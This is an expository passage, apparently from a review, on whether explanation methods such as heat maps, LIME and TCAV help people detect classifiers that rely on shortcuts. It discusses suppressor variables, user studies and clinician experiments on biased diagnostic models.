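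The experiment with animals and vehicles produced a similar result for a feature that covers the whole picture. Clark and colleagues described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much of the importance fell on lightness. In the biased data, animal pictures were darkened as often as vehicle pictures were lightened, so a map that reflected this shortcut should give lightness similar importance in both.

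Four of the five methods assigned lightness more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of the model's training data. The exception was Deconvolution. For models trained on biased data, it assigned lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures than in normal ones, while for the other models it showed no noticeable difference. A useful detector should distinguish biased models from the others in this way, but the effect was small, and Deconvolution did not show it with the watermark.

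### Suppressor variables

Even a method that ignored salience could highlight a feature that says nothing about the label. Suppose the label z is +1 or −1, and a model receives two measurements:

x₁ = z + n
x₂ = n

Here n is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, independent of the label. A rule that uses only x₁ is right 84.1% of the time, and one that uses only x₂ is right half the time, since x₂ is pure noise. But x₁ − x₂ equals z exactly, so a model that subtracts x₂ from x₁ is always right. A feature like x₂, which improves predictions without being predictive on its own, is called a suppressor variable.

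*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model may use the patient's age to work out whether a reading is unusual. An explanation that highlights age could lead a doctor to think the model treats older patients as more likely to have the disease.

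A watermark can work the same way. It mixes with the fur where it covers the dog, but a model could use the empty background to estimate how much brightness the watermark adds, then subtract that from the dog. An engineer who tried to fix the model by making it ignore those background pixels might make it less accurate.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common explanation methods do in such cases. If z = 1 and n = 2, the inputs to the model x₁ − x₂ are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 3 and −2, as does SHAP if it treats the features as independent. LIME's linear model also gives x₂ a nonzero weight. The nearest counterfactual on the decision boundary sets both measurements to 2.5, so it changes x₂, which is pure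 noise, as much as the informative x₁.

Wilming and colleagues also analysed noise that is only partly shared. If c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations, the best weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

If the correlation is 0.9 and the noise in x₁ has three times the spread of the suppressor, the suppressor gets 2.7 times the weight of the informative feature. A user who looked only at the top-ranked feature would then see a feature unrelated to the label.

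Deletion tests don't detect this. Deleting x₂ from the model x₁ − x₂ lowers its accuracy from 100% to 84.1%, so an explanation that highlights x₂ scores well on the test.

### Two meanings of importance

It is debatable whether giving weight to a suppressor is a mistake. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the label. x₂ is important only in the first sense, because changing it alone changes the output but it has no statistical relation to the label. Haufe and colleagues argue that users generally assume the second sense, so an explanation method should highlight only features associated with the label. Even in the first sense, the importance of x₂ is less clear than it seems, because in the data the noise raises x₁ and x₂ together, so the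 output x₁ − x₂ stays the same however much x₂ varies.

A watermark is a shortcut only if the model uses it as evidence of a dog. A heat map can at best show that the model's calculation involves the watermark. The model might be using the watermark as evidence, or subtracting it to detect the dog more accurately.

Some methods do give suppressors zero importance. One of them, Pattern, measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output. For the model x₁ − x₂, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Wilming and colleagues found that all the methods that passed their test use statistics of the training data, whereas most that failed use only the model.

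However, Pattern can raise the same false alarm as SHAP's full definition. If the cat and dog model ignores the watermark and outputs 2x, the watermark still has a covariance of 0.6 with the output in the biased data, so Pattern would report it as important. The covariance would be zero on balanced data, but balancing the data requires knowing about the watermark. Haufe and colleagues describe association with the label as necessary but not sufficient for importance.

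### Signed maps

Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which discards whether a pixel counted for or against a class. *What is relevant in a text document?*, a 2017 paper on applying LRP to text, explains that LRP provides this information. Signs might help to separate a shortcut from a suppressor. In the cat and dog example, the watermark contributes +2.77 to the "dog" score on every marked picture. In the suppressor example, the attributions of 3 and −2 add up to 1, which is the label, so the noise cancels out. Their absolute values add up to 5, so the cancellation looks like heavy reliance.

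An engineer could therefore add up the signed attributions over the whole watermark and average the totals over many pictures. A consistently positive total for "dog" would suggest a shortcut, while a total near zero would suggest that the model is ignoring or removing the watermark. Whether this works in a real network is an open question, since both the signs and the sizes of attributions can be misleading. The engineer would also need to know where the watermark is, so the method could only confirm a shortcut that she already suspected.

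### Choosing a control model

Comparing the suspect model with a control model helps only if the control was trained on the right data. In the table, Integrated Gradients gives an RIW of 1.80 for the model trained on biased data and 2.31 for the one trained without watermarks. An engineer who used the model trained without watermarks as her control would see the watermark highlighted more for the control than for her own model, and might decide that her model was sound. With a control trained on balanced data, the biased model does have the higher RIW, but the difference between 1.80 and 1.64 is hard to see on a heat map.

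A good control model must therefore have seen the watermark often without learning anything about the label from it. But an engineer who can train such a model could use it in place of the original, since it doesn't rely on the shortcut. Comparing heat maps is more useful to researchers testing whether an explanation method works than to someone deciding whether to deploy a model.

The results might also differ in other settings. Clark and colleagues tested small networks with three convolutional layers and used one pale, translucent watermark, although they got similar results when they varied its position. They left the explanation methods at their default settings because tuning them generally requires examples with known correct answers. The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found suggest that the problem is not limited to this watermark or these networks. No reply to the 2026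 paper seems to have been published by October of that year.

### Earlier discoveries

Clark and colleagues designed their study partly to re-examine a well-known case. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to find a photographer's tag on pictures of horses. The tag was bright on the heat maps and much more common on horse pictures than on others. Clark and colleagues argue that these two observations together persuaded people that LRP had revealed what the model had learned. In their own experiment, LRP highlighted a watermark just as readily when the model had learned nothing from it.

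The 2019 conclusion may still be right, because a bright tag can lead someone to a correct suspicion even if the tag would have been bright whether or not the model used it. To test whether the model relied on the tag, someone can remove it or add it to other pictures and see how the predictions change. The new experiment also used a different kind of model. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, a 2026 paper on tools for such searches, notes that the discovery concerned a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises the statistics of many small image patches. LRP may behave differently on it than on a neural network.

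*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) extended LRP to Fisher vector classifiers and compared the regions that influenced their predictions with those that influenced the predictions of deep networks on the same photographs. Such a comparison can show that two models behave differently, but neither is a control model unless someone has verified that it ignores the tag.

Salience may also have made explanation methods look better than they are in other research. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions and cancerous cells often stand out from the tissue around them, so a map that marks whatever stands out will seem to have found the medical evidence. The same could be true of tests with planted shortcuts. In 2022, heat maps located visible tags fairly well but did badly at locating blurred backgrounds. An edge filter would probably show the same pattern, because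 a tag adds edges and blurring removes them.

### Maps that fall in the right place

A highlighted tumour doesn't prove that a model is sound, just as a highlighted watermark doesn't prove that it uses a shortcut. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested this with a network that classified 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients by tumour type, of which there were three. They trained one version normally and another with an extra objective, which rewarded the network when the heat map of a flipped or cropped scan matched the original heat map flipped or cropped in the same way. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer.

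The extra objective moved the maps towards the tumours. The brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%, and the tumour's share of the total highlighting rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. But three tests of whether the highlighted areas affected the output gave inconsistent results. The score for restoring highlighted pixels to a blank image improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the score for deleting them worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and the score for deleting whole regions stayed at 0.57.

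This matters more because earlier researchers had shown that information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain a scan shows, is enough to predict the tumour type. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate even though the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. The networks may have relied on the surrounding anatomy, or Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong place.

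Akter and colleagues used one dataset, one type of network, one explanation method and one random seed, and deletion tests have the weaknesses already described. The study's results therefore can't establish that the network's reliance on the tumour stayed the same, but they show that a heat map can move onto the tumour without consistent evidence that the network relies on it more.

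## Whether people can pick out the biased model

Even when an explanation contains clear evidence of a shortcut, the reader can misjudge the model. Researchers have tested this by showing people explanations and asking them to judge a classifier, choose between two, or improve one. The main experiments, published between 2016 and 2023, gave conflicting results. In the earliest, people with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better of two text classifiers. In most of the later ones, which used images, explanations helped a little or not at all.

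### Choosing between two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers knew the basics about religion but were not machine learning experts. They compared two newsgroup classifiers, one trained on the original messages and one on the cleaned messages. The classifier trained on the cleaned messages was the right choice because it did much better on web pages, despite scoring lower on the newsgroup test set.

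Each worker saw six messages, with the two classifiers' explanations next to each message. Each explanation had at most six words. The worker then judged which classifier would do better in the real world.

The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers in each. The explanations came from either LIME or the method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The messages came from either random selection or submodular pick, which looks for a varied set of explanations. Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions. They did better with LIME than with the deletion method, and much better with submodular pick than with random selection.

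No group saw the messages and predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroups data without noticing the serious problems in it. That suggests the explanations mattered, but a separate study with other participants is a weak substitute for a control group.

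The side-by-side layout also made the task easier. If one list contains "Posting" and "Host" and the other contains words about religion, a worker can choose correctly without deciding whether either classifier is good enough to use.

### Deleting words to improve a classifier

In a second experiment, workers saw only the classifier trained on the original messages. They read explanations of ten messages, with ten words in each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ten people did this first, and for each person the researchers retrained the classifier without the words that person had marked. They showed each new classifier to five more people, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

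Average accuracy on the web pages rose with each round, although the workers didn't know these pages existed. Submodular pick produced a larger gain than random messages. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds of unskilled work took less than 11 minutes. With submodular pick, the workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds. At least half of the workers selected 174 of these words, and all of them selected 68.

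This agreement shows that people share a fairly clear idea of which words are relevant to religion. But the workers did not have to discover that the classifier was biased, because they were asked which of its words to delete. They might have deleted many words from an unbiased classifier too, but Ribeiro and colleagues did not test that.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the same paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 hand-picked photographs to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf had snow behind it, and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

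The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions. The classifier got eight right but mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

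| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large, and the answers also became more certain. Before the explanations, the students who mentioned snow had also suggested other patterns. LIME probably helped them settle on snow.

The size of the effect is hard to judge, however, because the same students answered twice and no control group took a second look at the pictures without explanations. A second look gives people more time to find the pattern, and repeating a question after showing new material suggests that the answer should change.

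A careful student could also work out the rule from the ten predictions alone, because the classifier's only two mistakes were on the only two pictures that broke the link between wolves and snow. Before seeing any explanation, nearly half of the 27 students had mentioned snow, and 17 already distrusted the classifier.

Finally, every student judged a bad classifier, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

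### Rating one model at a time

Adebayo and colleagues included models without defects in their 2020 experiment. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at pictures of dogs with a network's predictions and heat maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

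The shortcut model was trained on pictures in which each of ten dog breeds had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and an empty room for boxers. The normal model was trained on unaltered pictures. The table gives the ratings for three kinds of heat map.

| Heat map | Normal model: median (mean) | Shortcut model: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
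| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

On average, people rated the shortcut model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the normal model when they saw gradient maps or SmoothGrad, but slightly higher when they saw Integrated Gradients. Whichever type of heat map they saw, most participants said the shortcut model's map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people were uncertain about the shortcut model, because the ratings varied widely and some participants would still have recommended it. Participants firmly rejected a network trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because its predictions were wrong and rarely because of the heat maps. The paper's general conclusion, that people rely on predictions rather than explanations, therefore fits the other defects better than it fits the shortcut, for which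 ratings differed clearly with two of the three kinds of heat map.

It is uncertain whether the maps caused that difference, because no group rated the models without them. People may have noticed the problem from the altered pictures alone. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) criticised a similar dataset because animals pasted onto new backgrounds look artificial, which makes people suspect the background.

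### Ratings with and without a warning

The 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues added the missing control group. Its 200 participants included 30 machine-learning researchers and 52 people unfamiliar with the subject. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, using SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV's concept scores, a ranking of influential training examples, or only the model's predictions. The researchers warned one of two randomly chosen groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives each group's median ratings.

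| Explanation | No warning: normal model | No warning: shortcut model | Warning: normal model | Warning: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning or an explanation, people gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4, the same as the normal model. With any of the three explanations, unwarned people gave it a 3, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. Adebayo and colleagues still count this as a failure, because 3 is the middle of the scale and a tester who chooses it has not rejected the model. By that standard, only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model, with a median of 2.

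Comparing the two models within each group supports a somewhat different reading of the table. TCAV users rated the normal model one point above the shortcut model, with or without the warning, and so did SmoothGrad users. Among TCAV users, the warning lowered both ratings by a point. This brought the shortcut model below the middle of the scale, but it also meant that they no longer recommended the normal model. On these figures, the warning made TCAV users more suspicious without making them better at telling the models apart.

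People with the training-example ranking gave a median rating of 3 in all four conditions, so the ranking seems to have made them doubt every model. Among people without explanations, those warned that a model might have learned a shortcut rated the shortcut model higher than the normal one. The warning evidently did not help people who could see only a model's predictions.

Medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure, because a median can fall from 4 to 3 when only a few people change their minds, or stay the same when many do. The one-point gaps are evidence that explanations gave unwarned users some useful information, but they don't show how many of them reached the right conclusion.

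A rating also mixes people's judgement of what the model relies on with their judgement of whether that is acceptable. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some participants who gave the shortcut model a 3 or a 4 may therefore have noticed the shortcut and not minded it.

### Inspecting inputs and predictions

Sixt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people what a model relied on. They also wanted a stricter baseline than predictions alone, because people without an explanation method can still look for patterns in the model's answers across many inputs.

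The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. In a narrow range between the two, the position of the legs doesn't determine the animal. They made colour informative in that range, with Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so that a model could gain accuracy by using it. They also made the blocks' shape, which ranged from cubes to spheres, correlate with the position of the legs. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the label.

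Because they had generated the pictures, they could change one attribute at a time and see how the trained network responded. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, changing the colour 7.1%, and changing the shape of the blocks 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but not consistently in either direction.

They recruited 240 people with academic degrees through the website Prolific. Each person watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and then used one of three aids:

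- **Prediction grid:** 50 pictures in five columns, from those the network was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.
- **Counterfactuals:** rows in which a picture gradually changes so that the network's answer moves from one animal to the other.
- **Concepts:** sets of pictures in which highlighted regions show a pattern that software had found in the network's activations.

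Participants said whether each of five attributes was relevant or irrelevant to the system, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers discarded 48 people whose written reasons were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Relevant to the network? | Prediction grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
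| Position of the legs | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The simple grid worked far better than the concepts. The counterfactuals did slightly better than the grid overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. A user who compares inputs and predictions carefully may therefore gain little from an explanation method.

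But the overall figures hide a difference for colour, which was the hardest bias to find with the grid. In a preliminary study of 50 people, the result with the grid was 49%, no better than guessing. Counterfactuals raised this to 82%, probably because they let users watch the colour of a single animal change, whereas the grid makes users compare many different animals.

Counterfactuals also caused more false alarms. About 20% of the people who used them thought the background was relevant, compared with 4% of those who used the grid. The background did change slightly in the rows, about a tenth as much as the colour. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 took it as evidence that the background mattered and 9 dismissed it as too small.

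Participants who saw the concepts did worse than guessing, so the concepts misled them. Most of them said that the legs, colour and shape were irrelevant and the background was relevant. One complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". A highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or posture mattered, and the legs matter only in relation to the rest of the body. These concepts had no names, unlike those in TCAV, so the result doesn't contradict the 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in which TCAV did better.

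Many participants wrote reasons that assumed a rule must fit every picture. They thought that if colour mattered, all Peekies would be one colour and all Stretchies another, so they ruled colour out when they saw a blue Stretchy. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Real shortcuts usually have exceptions too, so a user with this expectation could notice a shortcut and still dismiss it.

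The experiment's questions named every attribute, so participants had to consider colour even if they would never have thought of it themselves. This makes the task closer to confirming a known shortcut than to finding an unknown one. The grid also can't reveal a shortcut that appears in none of its 50 pictures, just as a heat map of an untagged X-ray can't show that a model relies on tags.

### Choosing between two image classifiers

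The success with newsgroup messages might be due to the side-by-side choice rather than to the words. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people a similar choice with pictures. Both networks were supposed to detect trains and buses, but one had learned from mislabelled data, in which the pictures labelled as trains or buses showed cars, vans and trucks. This flaw resembles a spurious correlation in that a network has learned the wrong rule and a user has to find out. It is still a different problem, and Im and colleagues list spurious correlations among the problems they left for later work.

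They recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one who had misunderstood the directions. The participants studied 32 pictures with both networks' predictions, then answered 15 questions. Twelve asked which network was more likely to be right about a particular picture, and three asked which one a company should deploy. Some participants saw heat maps only with the 32 pictures, some also saw them with the questions, and some saw none.

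Im and colleagues drew one set of artificial maps by simple rules so that the difference between the two networks' maps always indicated the right answer. Real heat maps are unlikely to be this informative, so the artificial ones gave a rough upper limit on how much heat maps could help. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Heat map | With examples only | With examples and questions |
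|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| Artificial | 72.2 | 75.6 |

People without heat maps were right 67.8% of the time. None of the six figures differed significantly from this after a correction for the number of comparisons. The largest difference, a 19-point fall when people had SmoothGrad maps for the questions too, narrowly missed significance.

With about six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The published margins of error, about ten points either way, match a calculation that treats all the answers as independent. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the real margins are probably wider.

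The main difference between the networks was that one of them reacted to cars. In their written answers, 5 of the 12 people with artificial maps mentioned this, compared with 3 of the 24 with real maps and 1 of the 6 with none. Yet the artificial maps did not significantly improve people's choices. Im and colleagues suggest that other participants also noticed the reaction to cars but did not consider it a key part of the model's behaviour.

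### Predicting what the model will do

Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict the model's answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes such a test with a biased set of husky and wolf pictures. Participants studied examples of a classifier's behaviour and then predicted its answers on new pictures. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the researchers chose the new pictures so that the classifier was right on about half of them. A participant who correctly named the animal in every picture would therefore predict the classifier's answer only about half the time. To do better, people had to learn something about how the classifier went wrong.

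Three kinds of heat map significantly improved people's predictions over the baseline: Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Occlusion, which covers parts of a picture and records how the output changes. The plain gradient map was among the worst. These results are better evidence than the original husky experiment because the study had a comparison group and checked people's predictions against the classifier's actual behaviour instead of measuring their trust in it.

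However, no heat map raised people's accuracy above the baseline when they had to predict a network's mistakes on ImageNet, a large collection of harder photographs in 1,000 classes. The plain gradient map was the best method in another of the paper's tests, so a method that works for one task may not work for the next. Fel (2024) concluded in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, which includes the husky and wolf results, that heat maps are sufficient for identifying biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

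### Why the results differ

Comparing two models is easier than judging one alone. The newsgroups workers needed only to see that one list of words was worse than the other, and because they had to pick one, they could not fail by accepting or rejecting both. A quality tester with one model, like a developer who has trained only one, has to decide how much highlighting of the background is too much. Two equally perceptive testers may set different limits, which could account for some of the spread in the 2020 ratings.

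People also compared the train detectors side by side, however, and heat maps did not reliably help them choose. The form of the explanation seems to matter at least as much as the side-by-side comparison. A word such as "Posting" names the feature, while a heat map shows only where it is. Snow is easy to identify from a heat map because it fills the background and has an obvious name. The colour of a block animal is much harder to identify because its colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels.

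The experiments also differed in how much they told people about the shortcut. Sixt and colleagues named each attribute, and Adebayo and colleagues warned participants about spurious signals in half of their experimental conditions. The newsgroups workers had no such help, so their success is the best evidence that ordinary people can recognise a shortcut nobody has pointed out to them. That evidence is limited to text, where the shortcut was a readable word, and to two classifiers, one of which was known to be better. No experiment with images gives equally good evidence. The husky experiment comes closest, since nobody mentioned snow to the students, but the two mistakes among its ten pictures drew attention to the snow.

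Such mistakes are a strong clue, and people readily use them. Participants in the 2020 study had little trouble rejecting the network with random labels, because its predictions were plainly wrong. A shortcut that inflates test accuracy makes most predictions on ordinary pictures correct, so people have few such mistakes to notice.

Users would rarely see a display like the one in the husky experiment. In the worked example, the mistakes that reveal the cat and dog classifier's shortcut are unmarked dogs classified as cats and marked cats classified as dogs, which make up about 7.6% of pictures from the biased source. Ten pictures chosen at random would include two or more of these mistakes only about 17% of the time. Putting the watermark on 95% of the dogs and 5% of the cats would inflate the test accuracy much more and reduce the chance of seeing two or more such mistakes to about 4%.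 People who judge a model by its mistakes are therefore least likely to suspect a shortcut when it inflates the test accuracy most.

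## Whether explanations protect people who rely on a biased model

The participants in the last section's experiments mostly had to judge a model. A doctor who uses a model has to decide what to do for a particular patient, given the model's prediction. An explanation could protect her even if she never works out what is wrong with the model, as long as she notices that the reasons for this prediction make no sense and goes back to her own judgement. Researchers can test this by comparing how often people are right on their own, with biased advice, and with biased advice plus an explanation.

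### Clinicians with a biased assistant

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 and 2023 and published it in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause in each case. Each description included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

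Each clinician diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. Inside Precision Medicine reports that a standard model made the predictions for three of those six patients and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

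The researchers based the biases on patient characteristics. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another model that was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight patients, and its heat maps highlighted body fat.

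The table gives the percentage of diagnoses that the clinicians got right. Without any model, the figure was 73.0%.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Biased | 61.7 | 63.9 |

The standard model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps therefore recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Accuracy should have returned to about 73% if the heat maps had led clinicians to ignore the biased advice.

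The heat maps also made almost as much difference with the standard model (1.5 points) as with the biased one (2.2 points). If they protected people against bias, the difference should be much larger with the biased model.

However, the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. If each clinician made nine diagnoses with the biased model and all the diagnoses were independent, the margin of error on the 2.2 points would be roughly three points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because the diagnoses are not fully independent. The results are therefore compatible with anything from no benefit to a gain of five points, which would offset nearly half of the loss.

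Most of the harm came from lower specificity, the share of absent conditions that clinicians correctly ruled out. Clinicians accepted diagnoses of conditions that patients did not have, as one would expect when a model diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80.

Average accuracy could hide this harm. If the gains and losses in the table held in practice, advice with heat maps would raise average accuracy as long as the advice was biased for fewer than about a third of patients.

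### Why the heat maps did not help more

The heat maps in this study contained evidence of the shortcut. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made them obvious, showing that the model relied entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. The researchers expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions. In one example from the University of Michigan's version of the Malcom and Smith article, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heat map highlighted areas outside the lungs.

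Clinicians may have had trouble interpreting the heat maps. To recognise the bias from highlighted bones, a doctor has to think of bone density, connect it with age, and suspect that the model diagnoses pneumonia by age. She could distrust the prediction without working this out, but she might also assume that the map is imprecise or that the model has found something doctors don't know. Even if she thinks of age, she may consider it a good reason to suspect pneumonia, since older people get it more often. The clinicians also saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice that the model treated all old patients alike.

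Many of the participants were not looking for bias. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% did not know that a model could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographics.

A heat map also doesn't show the doctor the right diagnosis. If she decides that the model relied on the wrong features, she still has to make a difficult diagnosis herself, after seeing the model's suggestion. People often follow such suggestions even when they are wrong, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was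 wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Heat maps did not prevent this in another mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023). Radiologists who consulted a wrong suggestion made a wrong diagnosis 72% of the time. Error rates did not differ significantly between the groups with and without explanations, even though radiologists consulted the heat maps frequently, often before the suggestion itself. However, the researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the experiment did not test a real explanation method.

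### Whether training or better explanations would help

The JAMA study was an online survey whose participants were younger than average and mostly not specialists in reading X-rays. Radiologists might have understood the heat maps better, but they also followed wrong suggestions in both mammography experiments, and experience reduced the effect in Dratsch and colleagues' study without removing it.

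Warnings may help more. In an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified tissue samples for a disease. On the ten samples chosen to show the effect of the AI's bias, the 85 people who had its advice made an average of 2.21 errors, and the 84 who didn't made 0.69. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) used a similar task in three experiments on ways of presenting information about the AI, and concludes that warnings reduce people's adoption of its bias. The diseases and samples in these experiments were fictitious, partly to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, so it is less certain that a warning would work for a doctor who has her own ideas about the patient. In the 2022 ratings of dog-breed classifiers, a warning made people who had concept scores more suspicious of both sound and biased models.

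A more drastic solution is to hide bad predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, again using patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones so that the system wasn't perfect. Clinicians then saw a message that the model deferred to them instead of a prediction. The table compares treatment decisions for the conditions with such predictions.

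| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without a model. They may have assumed that a withheld prediction meant the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm that they understood that it did not mean this.

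This result is relevant to explanations because a revealing heat map can usually do no more than lead a doctor to disregard a prediction. Clinicians may not have returned to their unaided performance even when the wrong predictions were removed entirely, although the difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. A doctor who has already seen the prediction might find it even harder to ignore.

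Experience with decision-support tools may matter. When the model withheld its predictions, clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice missed treatments at a rate 13 points above the baseline, compared with 2 points for those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, so experience may not be the cause.

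In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model's advice. More detail did not always improve the clinicians' trust or their diagnoses.

### How much of the medical literature tests biased models

There is little evidence on this question. In their systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Only 11 considered whether explanations make people more or less likely to accept wrong predictions, and only six of those measured it explicitly.

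The results of those six studies were much less favourable than those for other outcomes. Of the 33 studies that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it, and of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions, 23 found an improvement. But of the six on wrong predictions, two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no difference, and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians followed the model 86% of the time even on cases the researchers had chosen because the model got them wrong.

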